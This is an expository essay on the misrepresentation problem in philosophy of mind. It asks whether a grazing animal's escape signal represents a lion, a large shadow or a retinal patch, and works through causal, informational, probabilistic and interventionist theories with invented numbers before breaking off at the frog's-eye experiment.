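# The misrepresentation problem: does a signal that triggers escape represent a lion or a large shadow?

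## One signal, several possible contents

In the philosophy of mind, the misrepresentation problem is how to explain that a physical state, such as the firing of a group of nerve cells, can be about something and still be wrong. The problem arises even for very simple creatures. Suppose a large shadow passes over a grazing animal and triggers a certain brain state, and the animal runs. Lions cast such shadows when they come close, but so do clouds, elephants and swaying trees, and the animal runs from those too. The brain state is often wrong if it represents a lion, but almost never wrong if it represents a large shadow. The animal runs at the same moments in either case, so an observer cannot tell from its running alone which of the two the state represents.

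The brain state is a signal, meaning an internal state of an animal or machine that something triggers and that affects behaviour. A signal's content is what it represents, and the signal is correct only if that content holds. A signal misrepresents when it occurs but its content does not hold. An observer might propose at least seven contents for the grazing animal's signal, and each implies a different set of cases in which the signal is mistaken.

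| Candidate content | Correct when | Mistaken when |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | a lion is close | a cloud, an elephant or a leopard casts the shadow |
| Predator | any animal that hunts the grazer is close | a cloud or an elephant casts the shadow |
| Danger | anything likely to harm the animal is close, a falling tree included | the source of the shadow is harmless (perhaps even a lion that has just eaten) |
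| Large shadow | a large shadow falls on the animal, whatever casts it | the signal arises with no shadow there, for instance because a dark leaf has drifted against the eye |
| Dark patch spreading across the eye | that pattern occurs on the eye, whether a shadow, a leaf or a film on a screen produces it | the signal arises without the pattern, from a stray nerve discharge or an electrode |
| Lion or large shadow | a lion is close, or a large shadow falls, or both | neither is the case |
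| "Flee" | the animal flees, and so carries out the instruction | the animal stays, which is a failure to carry out an instruction and not a false report |

"Lion or large shadow" differs very little from "large shadow", since lions trigger the signal through their shadows. Only in odd cases is one true and the other false. If a stray discharge produces the signal while a lion happens to be lying in the long grass, "lion or large shadow" is true by luck, while "large shadow" is false.

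The last row, "flee", differs from the other six because it is an instruction. Beliefs are true or false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that we judge a motor instruction by whether the body executes it correctly. A signal could also mean "flee" and have one of the other six contents. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that some representations, which she calls pushmi-pullyu representations, describe and direct at once. If the animal's signal is one of these, its content might be "lion here, so flee" or "large shadow here, so flee", which leaves open whether it represents a lion or a shadow.

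### Signal, content and target

It is easy to confuse what a signal represents with what it is applied to on some occasion. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The representation is a state of the person's brain, and its content is *cat*. The newspaper is what Robert Cummins calls the target, the thing the representation is aimed at on this occasion. The person is wrong because the target does not fall under the content.

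When a cloud passes over the grazing animal, the signal's target is the cloud, or more cautiously whatever is near the animal at that moment. We can know the target without knowing the content. The animal has misrepresented the cloud whether the content is "lion" or "danger", but in a different respect in each case.

For such a simple creature, the target may be just a place and a time. Millikan treats a beaver's warning splash this way. A beaver slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. On her account, the complete signal is the splash together with where and when it happens, and its content is that there is danger at that place and time. Likewise, "lion" in the table is short for "there is a lion here now".

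### Why a cause is not yet a content

The simplest theory would be that a signal represents whatever causes it. This is attractive because we ordinarily say that smoke means fire, and that the rings in a stump mean the tree was so many years old. Grice (1957) pointed out in *Meaning* that this natural kind of meaning requires the fact to hold, so one cannot say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles".

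Unlike spots, the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has measles, so it can be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who work on causal theories generally suppose that thoughts are like sentences in this respect. The animal's signal may well naturally mean a lion when a lion sets it off, but it cannot when a cloud sets it off and there is no lion. To count the second case as a mistake, we need a content that the signal keeps even when that content is false.

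A theory that equates a signal's content with its causes cannot account for misrepresentation. Suppose the signal means "lion" and a cloud sets it off. The cloud is now one of the signal's causes, so on this theory the content becomes "lion or cloud". A cloud is present, so the signal is correct. Cummins, in *Covariance II*, a chapter of his book *Meaning and Mental Representation*, makes the same argument about a cat that sets off somebody's mental symbol for dogs. He argues that any reason the theorist has for calling this an error is a better reason for thinking that we described the content wrongly to begin with.

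Cummins gives two reasons why counting only reliable causes would not exclude the occasional cloud or cat from a signal's content. First, any cause becomes reliable if we describe the circumstances in enough detail. A cat that sets off the symbol once does so reliably in situations exactly like that one. Second, some errors are regular. A person who cannot tell shrews from mice will regularly take shrews for mice. The grazing animal makes the same kind of error with low clouds, so clouds would still be part of the content.

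In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1984) put the difficulty more generally. He argued that only actual states of affairs can cause anything, so any state of affairs that causes a signal must obtain. If it is also the condition under which the signal is true, then the signal is true. A theory that assigns truth conditions on the basis of causes therefore seems able to assign them only to true signals. Fodor claimed that the causal theorists of the day had not found a way round this argument, but he did not call it decisive, and he still thought some causal theory was the best hope for explaining representation.

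Most writers resist the result that the animal's signal is never wrong, because they take the possibility of error to be part of representation. A state counts as the belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a dull day. If nothing could make a signal wrong, calling it correct would only mean that it occurred. There are exceptions, such as a representation with the content "something or nothing". Roche and Sober suggest a sensible limit in *Disjunction and Distality* (2021), which is that a theory may imply that some beliefs have contents that are never false, but not that misrepresentation is impossible.

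Both leading candidates therefore remain possible. "Large shadow" is almost never wrong, but the leaf against the eye shows that it can be, so it meets the requirement. Nor does a high rate of error rule out "lion". Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, defends the possibility that objects have no colours, in which case our experiences of colour reliably misrepresent the world. Even someone who doubts this about colour can accept that, without a further premise, the fact that a signal would be wrong most of the time is not an objection to a claim about its content.

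### Three questions about the same signal

Disagreements about the grazing animal usually mix three questions, and an answer to one of them may leave the others where they were.

The disjunction problem is to explain why a signal that either A or B can trigger means A, and is sometimes wrong, rather than meaning "A or B". Here A is a lion and B is a cloud. Roche and Sober stress that the rival contents are logically related, because if there is a lion, then there is a lion or a cloud. Both contents concern the same moment, and neither causes the other.

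The distality problem is how to determine which link in a causal chain a signal represents. The lion blocks the light and casts a shadow, the shadow darkens part of the eye, and the darkening sets off the signal. Every one of these events is a cause of the signal. The shadow is a cue, a nearer event through which a more distant thing sets off the signal. Hearing raises the same question. When a dog barks, the sound moves the eardrum and the eardrum moves a small bone in the middle ear, and we need to explain why the hearer thinks of the dog and not the bone. People's behaviour gives a strong reason to think they represent the distant object. Somebody who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which would make no sense if the person's visual state represented only a pattern of light. It is less clear whether the grazing animal's running supports a similar argument, because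 running is a sensible response to a lion but the animal runs from any large shadow.

The remaining question is which property a signal represents when several always occur together. Suppose that lions are the only predators where the animal lives, and its only danger. Then "lion", "predator" and "danger" all describe the same animal, rather than alternative causes, as "lion" and "cloud" do, or successive links in a causal chain. The standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its signal might represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving object, and in the frog's pond a single insect is usually all of these. Philosophers call this problem indeterminacy. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen responses to the indeterminacy objection since Fodor pressed it in 1990, and treats it as a main source of the suspicion that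 the project of explaining content in natural terms may fail.

The disjunction problem is separate from the question of how far back in the causal chain the content lies, so "large shadow" only appears to solve it. It replaces the ungainly list "lion or cloud or elephant or tree" with one simple property that covers everything on the list, but it does so by moving the content one link closer to the animal. Rejecting the list as artificial therefore gives no reason to prefer the lion to the shadow. Even if we can show that the signal represents the thing that casts the shadow, we still have to say whether it represents that thing as a lion, as a predator or as a danger.

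The disjunction problem differs slightly from the problem of error, though writers often treat them as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the case of a person who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of dogs. The question caused the thought, and the person has made no mistake, yet the thought does not mean "dog or question about Fido". Similarly, a herd member's alarm call at a real lion could set off the grazing animal's signal without any error. A theory on which the signal means "lion" still has to explain why the call is not part of its content.

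The modern debate began with Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation". Stampe argued against the view that representations work by resemblance. A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin Trudy equally well, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played a part in producing it. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) then based a theory of content on a notion of information instead of bare causation. Fodor named the disjunction problem in his 1984 paper, whose title refers to the University of Wisconsin, where much of this work was going on. Roche and Sober find the essence of that problem in a 1983 paper by Dretske, and they trace the distality problem back at least to David Armstrong in 1968.

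### What an answer may not assume

Somebody could simply decide what the signal represents. A red octagon at a crossroads means "stop" because people have agreed that it does, and a zoologist could likewise adopt the convention that the animal's signal stands for lions. That would explain how the zoologist uses the signal, but not how the animal could be wrong when no zoologist was there.

Fodor therefore required any satisfactory theory to have the form "R represents S if and only if C", where C contains no semantic terms, such as "means" or "true", and no intentional ones, such as "believes" or "intends". Philosophers call such a theory naturalistic. This condition rules out explaining error by appeal to a designer's intentions. When a voltmeter with corroded terminals reads zero, we can say it is wrong about the voltage because somebody built it to measure voltage, but the builder's intention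 itself has content, which would also need explaining. Fodor rejects appeals to a trainer for a similar reason. If a trained animal's signal means "lion" because its trainer would have corrected it for running from clouds, the content comes from what the trainer wants. An appeal to natural selection might avoid this objection, if selection can give a trait a function (an effect for which selection kept it) without anyone's having intended it.

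Avoiding the forbidden words is not enough either. Cummins gives the example of a theorist who identifies caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. That description picks out caloric without circularity, but it doesn't explain what caloric is. Similarly, a theorist could point to one occasion when a lion set off the signal and say that the signal represents whatever its mechanism responds to. This avoids the forbidden words but doesn't explain how the signal comes to represent anything.

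A naturalistic theory might also fail to assign the signal a single content. Fodor remarks in a note that there may be more than one way to satisfy a perfectly good condition C, and hence more than one thing that R could represent. He set this possibility aside in his paper, but it is a serious one for the grazing animal, especially when the candidates are "lion", "predator" and "danger". Anyone who insists that the signal must have exactly one of these contents needs an argument for that too.

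### The order of the tests

The available tests require different kinds of evidence. A test of correlation requires only a record of when the signal occurs and what is nearby. When lions and large shadows arrive together, this record cannot distinguish between them, so an experimenter has to present one without the other. A test of counterfactual dependence concerns what would still trigger the signal if its link with lions, or its link with clouds, were absent, which goes beyond the trials that anyone has run. A test of function requires evidence about which effect led natural selection or learning to keep the signal in the past. An experimenter can also trigger the signal when neither a lion nor a shadow is present and watch what the animal does. All of these tests have counterparts for the signals that artificial neural networks learn in training, where the experimenter can read and change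 the internal activity directly.

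## What correlation can settle

Suppose an observer watches the grazing animal at 1,000 moments and records whether a lion is close, whether a large shadow falls on the animal, and whether the signal occurs. The numbers in this example are invented. The signal occurs exactly when a dark patch spreads across the animal's eye. This happens in 95% of the moments with a large shadow, whatever casts the shadow, and in 2% of the moments without one, for instance when a leaf drifts against the eye.

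| Situation (invented numbers) | Moments | Moments with the signal, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Lion and large shadow | 50 | 47.5 |
| Lion, no large shadow | 10 | 0.2 |
| Large shadow, no lion | 200 | 190 |
| Neither | 740 | 14.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 252.5 |

In this record, the signal occurs 95% of the time when a large shadow falls and 2% of the time when none does, whether or not a lion is there. Lions therefore make no difference to how often the signal occurs, apart from the difference their shadows make. The observer can find this out only because lions and large shadows sometimes occur without each other. If lions are the only predators around, the record can't separate lions from predators in the same way. Even when the record can separate two candidates, a third factor such as the time of day might explain the pattern, and ruling that out takes an intervention.

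However, the fact that the signal depends on lions only through shadows does not show that it represents shadows. People also see lions only through the light that reaches their eyes, yet they think about lions. We need a rule for working out from the record what the signal represents.

### The best guess and the best trigger

Two simple rules use correlation to determine what a signal represents. Under the best-guess rule, a signal represents whatever is most probable given that the signal occurs. Under the best-trigger rule, it represents whatever makes the signal most probable. The table gives both probabilities for four candidates.

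| Candidate (invented numbers) | Probability given the signal | Probability of the signal given the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | 47.7 / 252.5 = 0.19 | 47.7 / 60 = 0.795 |
| Large shadow | 237.5 / 252.5 = 0.941 | 237.5 / 250 = 0.95 |
| Lion or large shadow | 237.7 / 252.5 = 0.941 | 237.7 / 260 = 0.914 |
| Dark patch on the eye | 1 | 1 |

The signal is wrong about 81% of the time if it means "lion" and about 6% of the time if it means "large shadow". "Lion or large shadow" is very slightly more accurate than "large shadow" (0.9414 against 0.9406), because it also covers the rare moment when a leaf happens to darken the eye while a lion without a shadow is close.

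That tiny advantage follows from logic. Whenever there is a large shadow, there is a lion or a large shadow. In general, if one content entails another, the weaker one is at least as probable given the signal. The best-guess rule therefore never ranks a content above a weaker one, and it tends to select contents so weak that the signal could hardly be false, such as "something or nothing is near", which has a probability of 1.

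The best-trigger rule does not have this defect. Adding the shadowless lions to the shadows lowers the probability of the signal from 0.95 to 0.914, so the rule ranks "large shadow" above "lion or large shadow". But it still ranks "lion" below both, since a lion without a shadow almost never triggers the signal.

Once the dark patch is on the list, both rules select it, because the signal occurs when and only when the patch does. We could leave the patch off, but then our choice of list would determine how far back in the causal chain the content lies, and we would need a reason for that choice.

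### Making the correlation perfect

In Fred Dretske's 1981 theory, as Artiga and Sebastián describe it in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, a state R carries information about a state S if, given certain background conditions, the probability of S given R is 1, but the probability of S given the background conditions alone is less than 1. On the invented numbers, the signal carries information about the patch but not about the lion or the shadow. Artiga and Sebastián raise two problems with this condition. It is extremely hard to find a state in nature that makes another certain, and if a state represents only what is certain given that state, it can never misrepresent.

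Dretske answered the second problem with a learning period. During this period, a teacher makes sure that only the right things set off the signal. Suppose someone raises the grazing animal in an enclosure where only lions cast large shadows and nothing else darkens its eye. Every signal then comes with a lion, so the probability of a lion given the signal is 1. The signal keeps its content after the training ends, so a signal set off by a passing cloud is false.

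The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two objections that Fodor made to this. The first is that there seems to be no principled point at which learning stops, since children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word before they settle on its use. The second is that a cloud crossing the enclosure on the last day of training would also have set off the signal, so the training is just as consistent with the animal's having learned "lion or cloud" as with its having learned "lion". A naturalistic theory cannot settle the matter by appealing to what the teacher intended.

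The enclosure also does nothing to solve the distality problem, because during training the lion, the shadow and the patch all have probability 1 given the signal. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, explain Dretske's reply using a frog. A fly can produce several different patterns on the frog's retina, any of which triggers the same neural state. That state may then indicate a fly without indicating any particular pattern. But it still indicates that one of the patterns is present, so the problem returns with a disjunction of patterns in place of a single one. Dretske recognised this, and appealed first to how specific the different pieces of information are and later to the function of the state.

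This theory also has a problem with simple creatures. Aizawa (1994) remarks in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* that Dretske did not believe in innate representations. If the grazing animal runs from the first large shadow it sees, its signal has had no learning period, so on this theory the signal would have no content and could not misrepresent anything.

Another way to make the correlation perfect is to count only what happens in normal conditions, an idea that Dennis Stampe introduced in 1977. A tree usually adds one ring a year, but in a very bad year it may add none. We can still say that twelve rings mean twelve years if the weather was normal. Similarly, the grazing animal's signal might mean "lion" because lions set it off in normal conditions, and clouds set it off only in abnormal ones.

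Suppose conditions are normal only when nothing except a lion casts a large shadow. This removes 200 of the invented moments. The signal occurs in 62.5 of the remaining 800, and a lion is close in 47.7 of those, so the probability of a lion given the signal rises from 0.19 to 0.76. The probability of the patch given the signal is still 1. The moments we removed contain four-fifths of all the large shadows that fall on the animal, so it is odd to call them abnormal. If we call them abnormal because the signal is wrong in them, we have assumed the content we set out to find.

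Fodor had two more objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reports. Even if only lions set off the signal in normal conditions, its content might be "lion in normal conditions" rather than "lion". And if it means "lion" in normal conditions, we still need a reason why it means the same in other conditions, since in cloudy weather it might mean "lion or cloud".

### Doing without certainty

Later theories gave up the demand for probability 1. Dan Lloyd's version, from his 1989 book *Simple Minds*, builds on the best-guess rule. That rule alone would favour disjunctive contents. As Aizawa explains, Lloyd blocks them by stipulating that only natural events can be represented and that an arbitrary combination of events is not a natural event.

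Lloyd also requires at least two input channels. His example is a simple creature called Squint, which has two light detectors and a signal that occurs only when both fire. The signal represents a light where the detectors' fields of view overlap, but two separate lights, one in each field, can also set it off, and then it is false. The theory therefore allows error, but it would give little support to reading the escape signal as "lion". A large shadow falling on an animal seems as natural an event as a lion's approach, and on the invented numbers it is about five times as probable given the signal.

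Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) relies on comparisons instead. Artiga and Sebastián reduce his theory to two conditions. The first, the best-trigger rule, requires that the signal be more probable given its content than given anything else. The second requires that the content be more probable given this signal than given any of the animal's other signals. This second condition explains, for example, why a state that responds to all mammals does not represent dogs when the same brain has a state more specific to dogs. Eliasmith (2005) proposes a related idea, the statistical dependence hypothesis, which says that a neural response represents whichever of its causes it has the strongest statistical dependence with.

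These theories allow for occasional error because they don't require certainty, but Artiga and Sebastián argue that they don't allow for enough. Predators avoid the dronefly, a harmless insect, because it looks like a honeybee. A predator's brain state might respond to droneflies at least as strongly as to bees, particularly if bees evolve to look less like their imitators. Usher's first condition would then rule out "bee" as the state's content. But if the state represented droneflies, it would be hard to explain why the predator turns down harmless food.

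They also think that content should not depend so heavily on how common things are. If it did, killing some bees could change what an animal's state represents. Under the best-guess rule, a few weeks without clouds could likewise change what the grazing animal's signal represents, because a lion would become much more probable given the signal.

### Eight theories and 240 hybrids

Roche and Sober examined systematically whether a better formula could avoid these problems. They call a causal theory purely probabilistic if it fixes a signal's content using only a list of the signal's possible causes and the probabilities connecting them with the signal. They say a theory can solve the disjunction problem if at least one set of probabilities makes it give the content X and not "X or Y". It can solve the distality problem if at least one set makes it give the middle link of a causal chain and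 not a nearer or more distant one. This test is very easy, so a theory that fails it should be rejected, but passing is only a small success.

Their disjunction problem concerns alternatives that exclude each other, but a lion and a large shadow can occur together, because lions cast shadows. To apply their result, we have to compare "lion" with "shadow without a lion", and both with "lion or shadow". Given the signal, the probability of a shadow without a lion is 0.75, and such a shadow triggers the signal 95% of the time. The last two columns of the table below give the verdicts for the invented numbers.

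| The signal represents X if and only if | Can solve disjunction | Can solve distality | Lion, shadow without a lion, or "lion or shadow"? | Lion, shadow or patch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is certain given the signal | no | no | none of them | patch |
| the signal is certain given X | yes | no | none of them | patch |
| X and the signal raise each other's probability | yes | no | all of them | all of them |
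| X is the most probable candidate given the signal | no | yes | "lion or shadow" | patch |
| the signal is more probable given X than given any other candidate | yes | no | shadow without a lion | patch |
| the signal raises the probability of X by the largest amount | yes | no | "lion or shadow" | patch |
| X raises the probability of the signal by the largest amount | yes | no | shadow without a lion | patch |

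There are seven rows rather than eight because the third covers two equivalent theories, one about the signal raising the probability of X and one about X raising the probability of the signal. The fifth and last rows always agree, because subtracting the signal's overall probability from every candidate's figure does not change their order. Roche and Sober count those two as distinct, but their result doesn't depend on that distinction.

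"Shadow without a lion" is a bizarre content, since it would make the signal false whenever a lion is there. The best-trigger rule selects it because lions sometimes arrive without a shadow. With other probabilities, the theories that can solve the disjunction problem would give the intended answer. In Roche and Sober's example, X always sets off the signal and Y does so only about 15% of the time. The signal then raises the probability of X from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowers the probability of "X or Y" from 0.82 to 0.61.

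No theory on the list can solve both problems. The best-guess rule fails on disjunction for the reason already given. The best-trigger rule can succeed because the probability of the signal given "X or Y" is an average of its probabilities given X and given Y, and an average cannot exceed the higher of the two.

What makes the distality problem so stubborn is the structure of a causal chain. Suppose a shadow affects the signal only by way of the patch. Then the following equation holds:

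P(signal given shadow) − P(signal) = F × [P(signal given patch) − P(signal)]

where F = [P(patch given shadow) − P(patch)] / [1 − P(patch)].

Unless a shadow guarantees a patch, F is less than 1 and the shadow raises the probability of the signal by less than the patch does. On the invented numbers, F is 0.93 for the shadow, and the corresponding figure for the lion is 0.73. The correlation weakens with each step away from the eye, so if a signal represents whatever it correlates with most strongly, this one represents the patch at the eye.

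The best-guess rule can avoid this when any of several nearer events can trigger the signal, because then none of them has to be very probable given the signal. Roche and Sober give a case in which the middle link has a probability of 0.68 and its neighbours 0.64 and 0.63. But the rule also favours disjunctions, and the disjunction of all the nearer events may be more probable than the middle link.

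Any two or more of the seven conditions can be joined by "and" or by "or", which gives 120 hybrids of each kind. None of them solves both problems. An "and" hybrid excludes whatever any of its conditions excludes. If it includes the best-guess condition, it can never give X instead of "X or Y". If it includes a condition that always favours the nearest cause, it can never give the middle link. Only one "and" hybrid avoids both restrictions, but it requires X to be certain given the signal, which is impossible if Y sometimes triggers the signal. An "or" hybrid accepts every unwanted content that any of its conditions accepts.

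Roche and Sober consider three responses. The first weakens the theories so that each states only a sufficient or only a necessary condition for having a content. A sufficient condition cannot rule anything out, so it solves neither problem, and the necessary conditions produce the same pattern of successes and failures as the original theories. The second response replaces the theories' measures with the standard statistical measure of correlation, or with mutual information, which measures how much one set of alternatives tells us about another. Both versions can solve the disjunction problem but not the distality problem.

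The third response, the only one they find promising, changes how we measure a signal's support for a content. For each candidate content X, we square the probability of X given the signal and subtract the square of X's original probability. If we then choose the candidate with the largest result, the theory can solve both problems. They admit that the measure looks strange and that nobody has explained why we should square the probabilities. It also fails a slightly harder version of the disjunction problem, in which both X and Y make the signal more probable. The grazing animal is an example of this version, because the signal's overall probability of 0.25 rises to 0.795 given a lion and to 0.95 given a shadow without a lion.

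So their result does not prove that every theory of this kind must fail, and they compare giving up now to abandoning a scientific research programme because of one unsolved problem. People still propose new theories. *Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass 2020), for example, offers an information-theoretic account as a solution to the misrepresentation and disjunction problems. Given how the theories above fared, any such proposal should be checked for how it treats the patch.

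### Comparing hypotheses by their predictions

Much of this difficulty comes from asking for a single content. Correlation can easily explain how a signal can be false. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief's content is whatever it is positively correlated with. The signal raises the probability of a lion from 0.06 to 0.19, so it is positively correlated with lions but still usually wrong about them. However, it is also positively correlated with shadows and patches.

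In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober ask what counts as evidence for one hypothesis about a signal's content over another, rather than what gives the signal its content. They begin with whether we should expect false beliefs at all. They compare two imaginary frogs. One forms the belief "fly or pellet" and is never wrong, but it eats pellets. The other forms separate beliefs about flies and pellets and sometimes confuses them. If pellets are common and harmful enough, the second frog does better, even if it makes many mistakes. So we have no reason to presume that a signal has whichever content makes it true most often.

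To compare hypotheses they use the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), which estimates how well a statistical model will predict new data:

AIC(M) = log P(data given the fitted model M) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, the quantities set to make the model fit the data as well as possible. The criterion subtracts k because a complicated model can fit old data perfectly and predict new data badly. A curve with fifteen parameters can pass exactly through fifteen points, which gives it a score of log 1 − 15 = −15. A straight line with an error term has only three parameters, so if it gives the data a probability of 2/3, it scores log(2/3) − 3 ≈ −3.4. A higher score is better, so the criterion favours the line even though it fits less well.

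Roche and Sober explicitly assume that a neural state means whatever raises the probability of its occurring when other causal factors are held fixed. A hypothesis about content therefore scores the same as the corresponding hypothesis about causes. "Flies cause the state" and "flies or pellets cause the state" have one adjustable parameter each, so the one that fits the data better scores better. The fly hypothesis does so if, for instance, the state is common whenever there is a fly and much rarer when there is only a pellet. The fly hypothesis implies that the frog has more false beliefs, but this does not count against the hypothesis.

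We can apply the same method to the invented record, treating the average counts as data. "Large shadow" scores about −124, "lion or shadow" −150, "shadow without a lion" −260 and "lion" −524. "Large shadow" therefore ranks above the weaker "lion or shadow", which could never happen under the best-guess rule, and above the bizarre winner of the best-trigger rule. But the patch scores higher than all four, at −1, because it predicts the signal perfectly and has only one parameter.

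Roche and Sober do have a way for a distant cause to score higher than a nearer one. Suppose ten different patterns on the retina trigger the frog's state with different strengths. A model of these patterns needs ten parameters, so it scores about −10.1 even if it gives the data a probability of 9/10. A model with flies as the only cause needs one parameter and scores higher, at −3.3, even if it gives the data a probability of only 1/10. They acknowledge that this depends on the patterns having different strengths. If all ten raise the probability of the state by the same amount, the retinal model needs only one parameter and scores higher than the fly model, at −1.1.

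Their argument does not carry over to the grazing animal, whose signal responds to a single kind of patch. Even if we divided the patch into ten patterns with a parameter for each, a perfect fit would score −10, much higher than the shadow's −124. The penalty for complexity stays the same as observations accumulate, but the difference in fit grows. A distant cause can therefore score higher when data are scarce, or when it predicts the signal almost as well as the nearer causes do, but over a long record of the animal's signal the patch will score higher.

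The criterion also cannot assess causes that nobody has recorded. Data about flies and pellets don't show whether lumps of coal set off the frog's state. A good score is not evidence that a hypothesis is true, because a false but simple model can predict better than a true and complicated one. Roche and Sober do not claim that their assumption linking causes to content is an adequate theory of meaning. Someone who thinks a signal's content depends on what the signal is for can accept all these scores as assessments of its causes and still hold that the signal means "lion".

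## Separating the lion from its shadow by experiment

In the invented record, the signal is more frequent when a lion is close, but the lion may not be causing it. Suppose lions hunt in the late afternoon, when the sun is low and trees cast long shadows. The signal would then be more frequent around lions even if no lion ever cast a shadow on the animal. To rule this out, an experimenter has to control when lions appear and check whether the signal follows.

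An intervention changes one variable from outside, so that other variables change only as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention, drawn from the philosopher James Woodward's 2003 work. The conditions below are worded for an experimenter who introduces a lion to see whether it affects the signal.

- The experimenter alone determines whether a lion is there, so lions no longer come and go for their own reasons.
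- The experimenter's action does not affect the signal except through the lion. Bringing the lion in a tall truck would break this condition, because the truck casts a shadow too.
- Nothing that prompts the experimenter to act also affects the signal by another route. Releasing lions only when the sun is low would break this condition.
- The action leaves every other cause of the signal as it was, apart from those that lie between the lion and the signal. The lion's own shadow may therefore change, but the clouds may not.

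The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y given do(X)) for the probability of Y when an intervention sets X, and P(Y given X) for its probability when we only observe X. A storm is more probable when we see a barometer fall, but not when we push its needle down ourselves. In the invented example, if we assume that nothing affects both the lions and the signal, the two probabilities are equal and we can take them from the record. The signal occurs in 0.795 of the moments with a lion and 0.22 of those without one (204.8 of 940), so introducing a lion raises the probability of the signal by 0.58. This is the lion's total effect, including its effect through its shadow.

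### Four kinds of trial

To separate the lion from the shadow, the experimenter has to control both.

| Trial | How the experimenter arranges it | Probability of the signal (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Lion and large shadow | a lion comes close with the sun behind it | 0.95 |
| Lion, no large shadow | a lion comes close, but on the side away from the sun | 0.02 |
| Large shadow, no lion | a board passes between the animal and the sun | 0.95 |
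| Neither | nothing happens | 0.02 |

As in the record, the lion makes no difference once the shadow is held fixed, so its direct effect is zero. A large shadow raises the probability of the signal by 0.93 whether or not there is a lion. A lion raises the probability of a large shadow from 0.21 to 0.83, or by 0.62. The lion's effect through the shadow is therefore 0.62 times 0.93, or 0.58, which is its whole effect on the signal.

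We can do the same thing to the shadow. Suppose the animal wears goggles that control the pattern of light on its eye. The signal depends only on the dark patch, so once the goggles hold the patch constant, the shadow's direct effect on the signal is also zero. If the experimenter could also hold constant the activity of the light-sensitive cells behind the patch, the patch would lose its effect too.

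On Woodward's definition, one thing is a direct cause of another only relative to a chosen set of variables. The lion is a direct cause of the signal if we consider only lions and signals, but not once we add shadows and hold them fixed. In a chain like this one, holding more links fixed moves the direct cause closer to the signal, until it is the last event before the signal. If a signal represented its most direct cause, no animal could represent anything outside its own head. Choosing the cause with the largest total effect is no better. The total effects are 0.58 for the lion, 0.93 for the shadow and 1 for the patch, so the patch again comes first.

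The four trials do not show which signals are mistakes, because someone who thinks the signal means "lion" and someone who thinks it means "large shadow" can agree on every number in the table.

But people who disagree about what the signal represents may also disagree about whether an experimenter has carried out the right trial. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) give an imaginary example in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Sofia thinks that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar sets B to 5 and finds that A has changed. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too, and she accepts his next attempt only because A stays the same. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule, any causal model that fits the original observations also passes every experiment. Similarly, if the animal ran from a lion on the side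 away from the sun, a defender of "large shadow" could insist that some shadow must have reached it. To prevent this, the experimenter should say beforehand what counts as a trial without a shadow, such as one in which a light meter next to the animal shows no drop in light.

### How specific a cause should be

Even if we agree that the shadow matters, we could still call the cause a lion's shadow, a large shadow or a change in the light. The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, containing neither too little nor too much. Woodward explains this in *Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021) with Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo holds that the target's being red, not its being scarlet, caused her to peck, since she would have pecked at any other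 shade of red.

Woodward distinguishes two ways such a claim can go wrong. The claim that Sophie pecked because the target was coloured is false, since it implies that she would also peck at a blue one. It isn't false to say that she pecked because the target was scarlet, but this leaves out that other reds would have worked too.

The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober gave a good reason for treating the two differently. Suppose Y is 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. It would be odd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6 just because X's being 22 would have done the same. Woodward agrees, and treats the proportionality of causal claims as a matter of degree rather than a condition for their truth. So it can be true that a lion's shadow set off the signal, even though "large shadow" is a more proportional description of the cause.

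Proportionality is useful for comparing descriptions of a single link in the chain. "Large shadow" is better than "lion's shadow", which omits clouds, and better than "shadow of any size" if small shadows have no effect. By the same rule, "lion" is too specific, because leopards, elephants and clouds trigger the signal too. "Large thing between the animal and the sun" is better, just as "red" is better than "scarlet" when any shade of red has the same effect. "Predator" is a little better than "lion" but still omits elephants and clouds.

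The rule does not determine which link to choose. Scarlet is a way of being red, but a lion isn't a way of being a shadow, so the pigeon example does not apply directly. We could instead count the exceptions to each description, but we would again choose the patch, because its description has no exceptions.

### Frogs, toads and birds

In the best-known experiment on a signal of this kind, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*) recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of its eye. The frog faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across. Small magnets held the objects against the inner surface, and the experimenters moved them with a larger magnet on the outside. For each fibre, they looked for the feature that produced the strongest response, with changes in everything else making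 little difference.

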